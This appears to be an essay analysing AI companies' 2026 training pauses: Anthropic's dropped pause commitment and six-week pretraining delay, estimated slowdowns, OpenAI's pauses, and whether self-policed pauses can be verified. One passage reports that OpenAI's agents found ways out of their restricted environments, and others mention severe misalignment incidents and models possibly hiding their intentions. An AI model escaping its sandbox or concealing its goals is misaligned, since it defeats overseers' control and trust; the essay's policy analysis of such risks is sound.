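In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had promised to pause training of powerful models if they became too capable for it to control. It dropped that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safety measures while others carried on. Under the revised policy, it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

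The old promise was an if-then commitment, in which a company says what safeguards it will have in place if its models reach a certain capability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared such commitments to the first version of a product. He expected them to be vague and poorly justified at first, and thought companies should publish them early and keep revising them, because mature risk research could take decades.

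This is a good argument for revising the details, such as how to measure a model's hacking ability. It is a weaker argument for revising the promise to stop, which protects the public only if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business. The competition that Anthropic cited in February was also the main reason a promise was needed.

Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run anyway. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to raise its standards for alignment and security, mainly to align the model better and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the run further if needed.

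The announcement does not specify how good the security or alignment must be. If pretraining starts in January, outsiders will know that Anthropic was satisfied without knowing what standard it used.

### How much the delays slow AI down

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much Anthropic's measures, and the longer waiting period Amodei wants the law to require, would delay more capable AI. The table's two milestones are AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

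| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Putting off one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones | About 2 weeks to the first milestone and 4 weeks to the second |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days instead | About 2 months to the first and 3.5 to 5 months to the second |

A six-week delay has little effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. On these figures, delaying the run by two or three weeks delays dangerous capabilities by about a day. A waiting period has more effect because it applies again to each new model.

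Lifland warns that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain, and thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that Anthropic keeps the rule for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, although Amodei calls the rule an experiment. The estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait assumes a start in January 2027 and a wait after every small improvement, so the delay would be shorter if only major advances triggered a wait.

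Going by the same figures, the six-week delay seems to lose very little time. If it also delayed the benefits of advanced AI by two and a half days, about 21,000 people would die who might have lived, based on the earlier guesses that AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths and has an even chance of arriving safely. A three-in-a-million reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone would save slightly more lives on average.

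Nobody can measure such a small change in risk. But Anthropic aimed to improve security and alignment, which the number of days gained does not measure. The delay could be well worth it if better security stops a rival from stealing the model.

### Did the pauses work?

Supporters of short, conditional pauses can fairly cite these cases, because no pause had turned into a ban. Like the recombinant DNA scientists, the companies wanted to get back to work, so they had a strong reason to find out what would let them restart. They also restarted some work before the rest, so they did not have to solve every problem first.

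The summer halt was also useful. OpenAI's agents found ways out of their restricted environments, and engineers closed these escape routes before training resumed. There was further trouble in September, but the halt may have prevented something worse, and OpenAI did stop again when its safeguards failed.

A sceptic could answer that a company shows little by setting its own condition, deciding for itself that the condition is met, and telling everyone afterwards. The blog Tech Trenches applies this argument to Anthropic's November delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see pretraining begin. Anthropic meanwhile kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

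In the LessWrong comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the delay might just be an ordinary gap between training runs. People had raised a similar doubt about the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Astral Codex Ten reported that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big run anyway.

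Anthropic probably did not invent the delay. In October it had told investors, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement there could have brought legal trouble, and a reader on LessWrong expected an employee to expose a fake pause. But neither investors nor employees have told the public whether the run would otherwise have been ready in November, or what Anthropic needs to achieve by January.

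The 14-day wait is even harder to check. Anthropic exempts safety, security and alignment work, so someone has to decide whether an experiment is safety research or an attempt to make the next model more capable. Amodei suggests an outside evaluator could judge this, but Tech Trenches points out that he does not say anyone will check which jobs used the new model.

Outside evaluators already have some access. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to late October, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Zvi complains that AI companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

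OpenAI's September pause is the best evidence for the first view, because the company published a condition, did the work and described some of the flaws it found. Anthropic's November delay is much weaker evidence, at least until it ends. OpenAI could have strengthened its case with little extra effort by having METR or Redwood check the repairs before it resumed training.

The sceptics are more convincing about longer pauses, because none of these cases shows whether a company would keep waiting if the evidence stayed bad. Engineers can close a network gap or install a monitor in a few weeks, but they do not know how to prove that a very capable model isn't hiding its intentions. Neither company made such proof a condition for resuming.

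A company can also misjudge its own models in good faith. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as the July incidents revealed. If it had paused until those checks looked reassuring, it would have resumed too soon.

### Why a binding international pause would be different

Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company from pacing across the industry. Managers can slow their own company by choosing safety over speed, but slowing the whole industry requires governments and companies to coordinate in a way that others can verify. The pauses of 2026 did not test whether they can do this.

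An agreement between countries would need inspectors and control over the supply of chips. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, for example, describes a hardwired pause that would control rare earths as well as chips. OpenAI and Anthropic only had to stop using chips they already controlled, and anyone who disobeyed would have been defying an employer rather than another country with an army.

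The pauses were also too short to cause the problems people worry about with longer ones. If companies' computing power grew eightfold over a three-year pause, it would grow only about 8% in six weeks at the same rate.

Foreign rivals also had little time to respond. If all American progress stopped for six weeks while China continued at full speed, the United States would lose about a fifth of its lead, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of that lead. Anthropic's delay stopped much less progress than that. It is therefore little evidence of what China would do during a pause of several years, or of whether the United States would keep its side of the agreement if China seemed to be cheating.

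Who can end a pause also matters. A company can restart as soon as its managers agree, and they usually want to. Under a treaty, a country that is behind might prefer to keep its rival waiting, or a government might fear blame for what the next model does. The treaty's members could then disagree for decades, as members of the International Whaling Commission have.

Governments could still borrow some of the companies' procedures, such as reviewing each training job separately and stopping work when staff cannot quickly explain an alarm. But they would need much faster disclosure. OpenAI resumed training 22 days before announcing it, and a country that learned that late that a rival had resumed might already have secretly resumed its own training.
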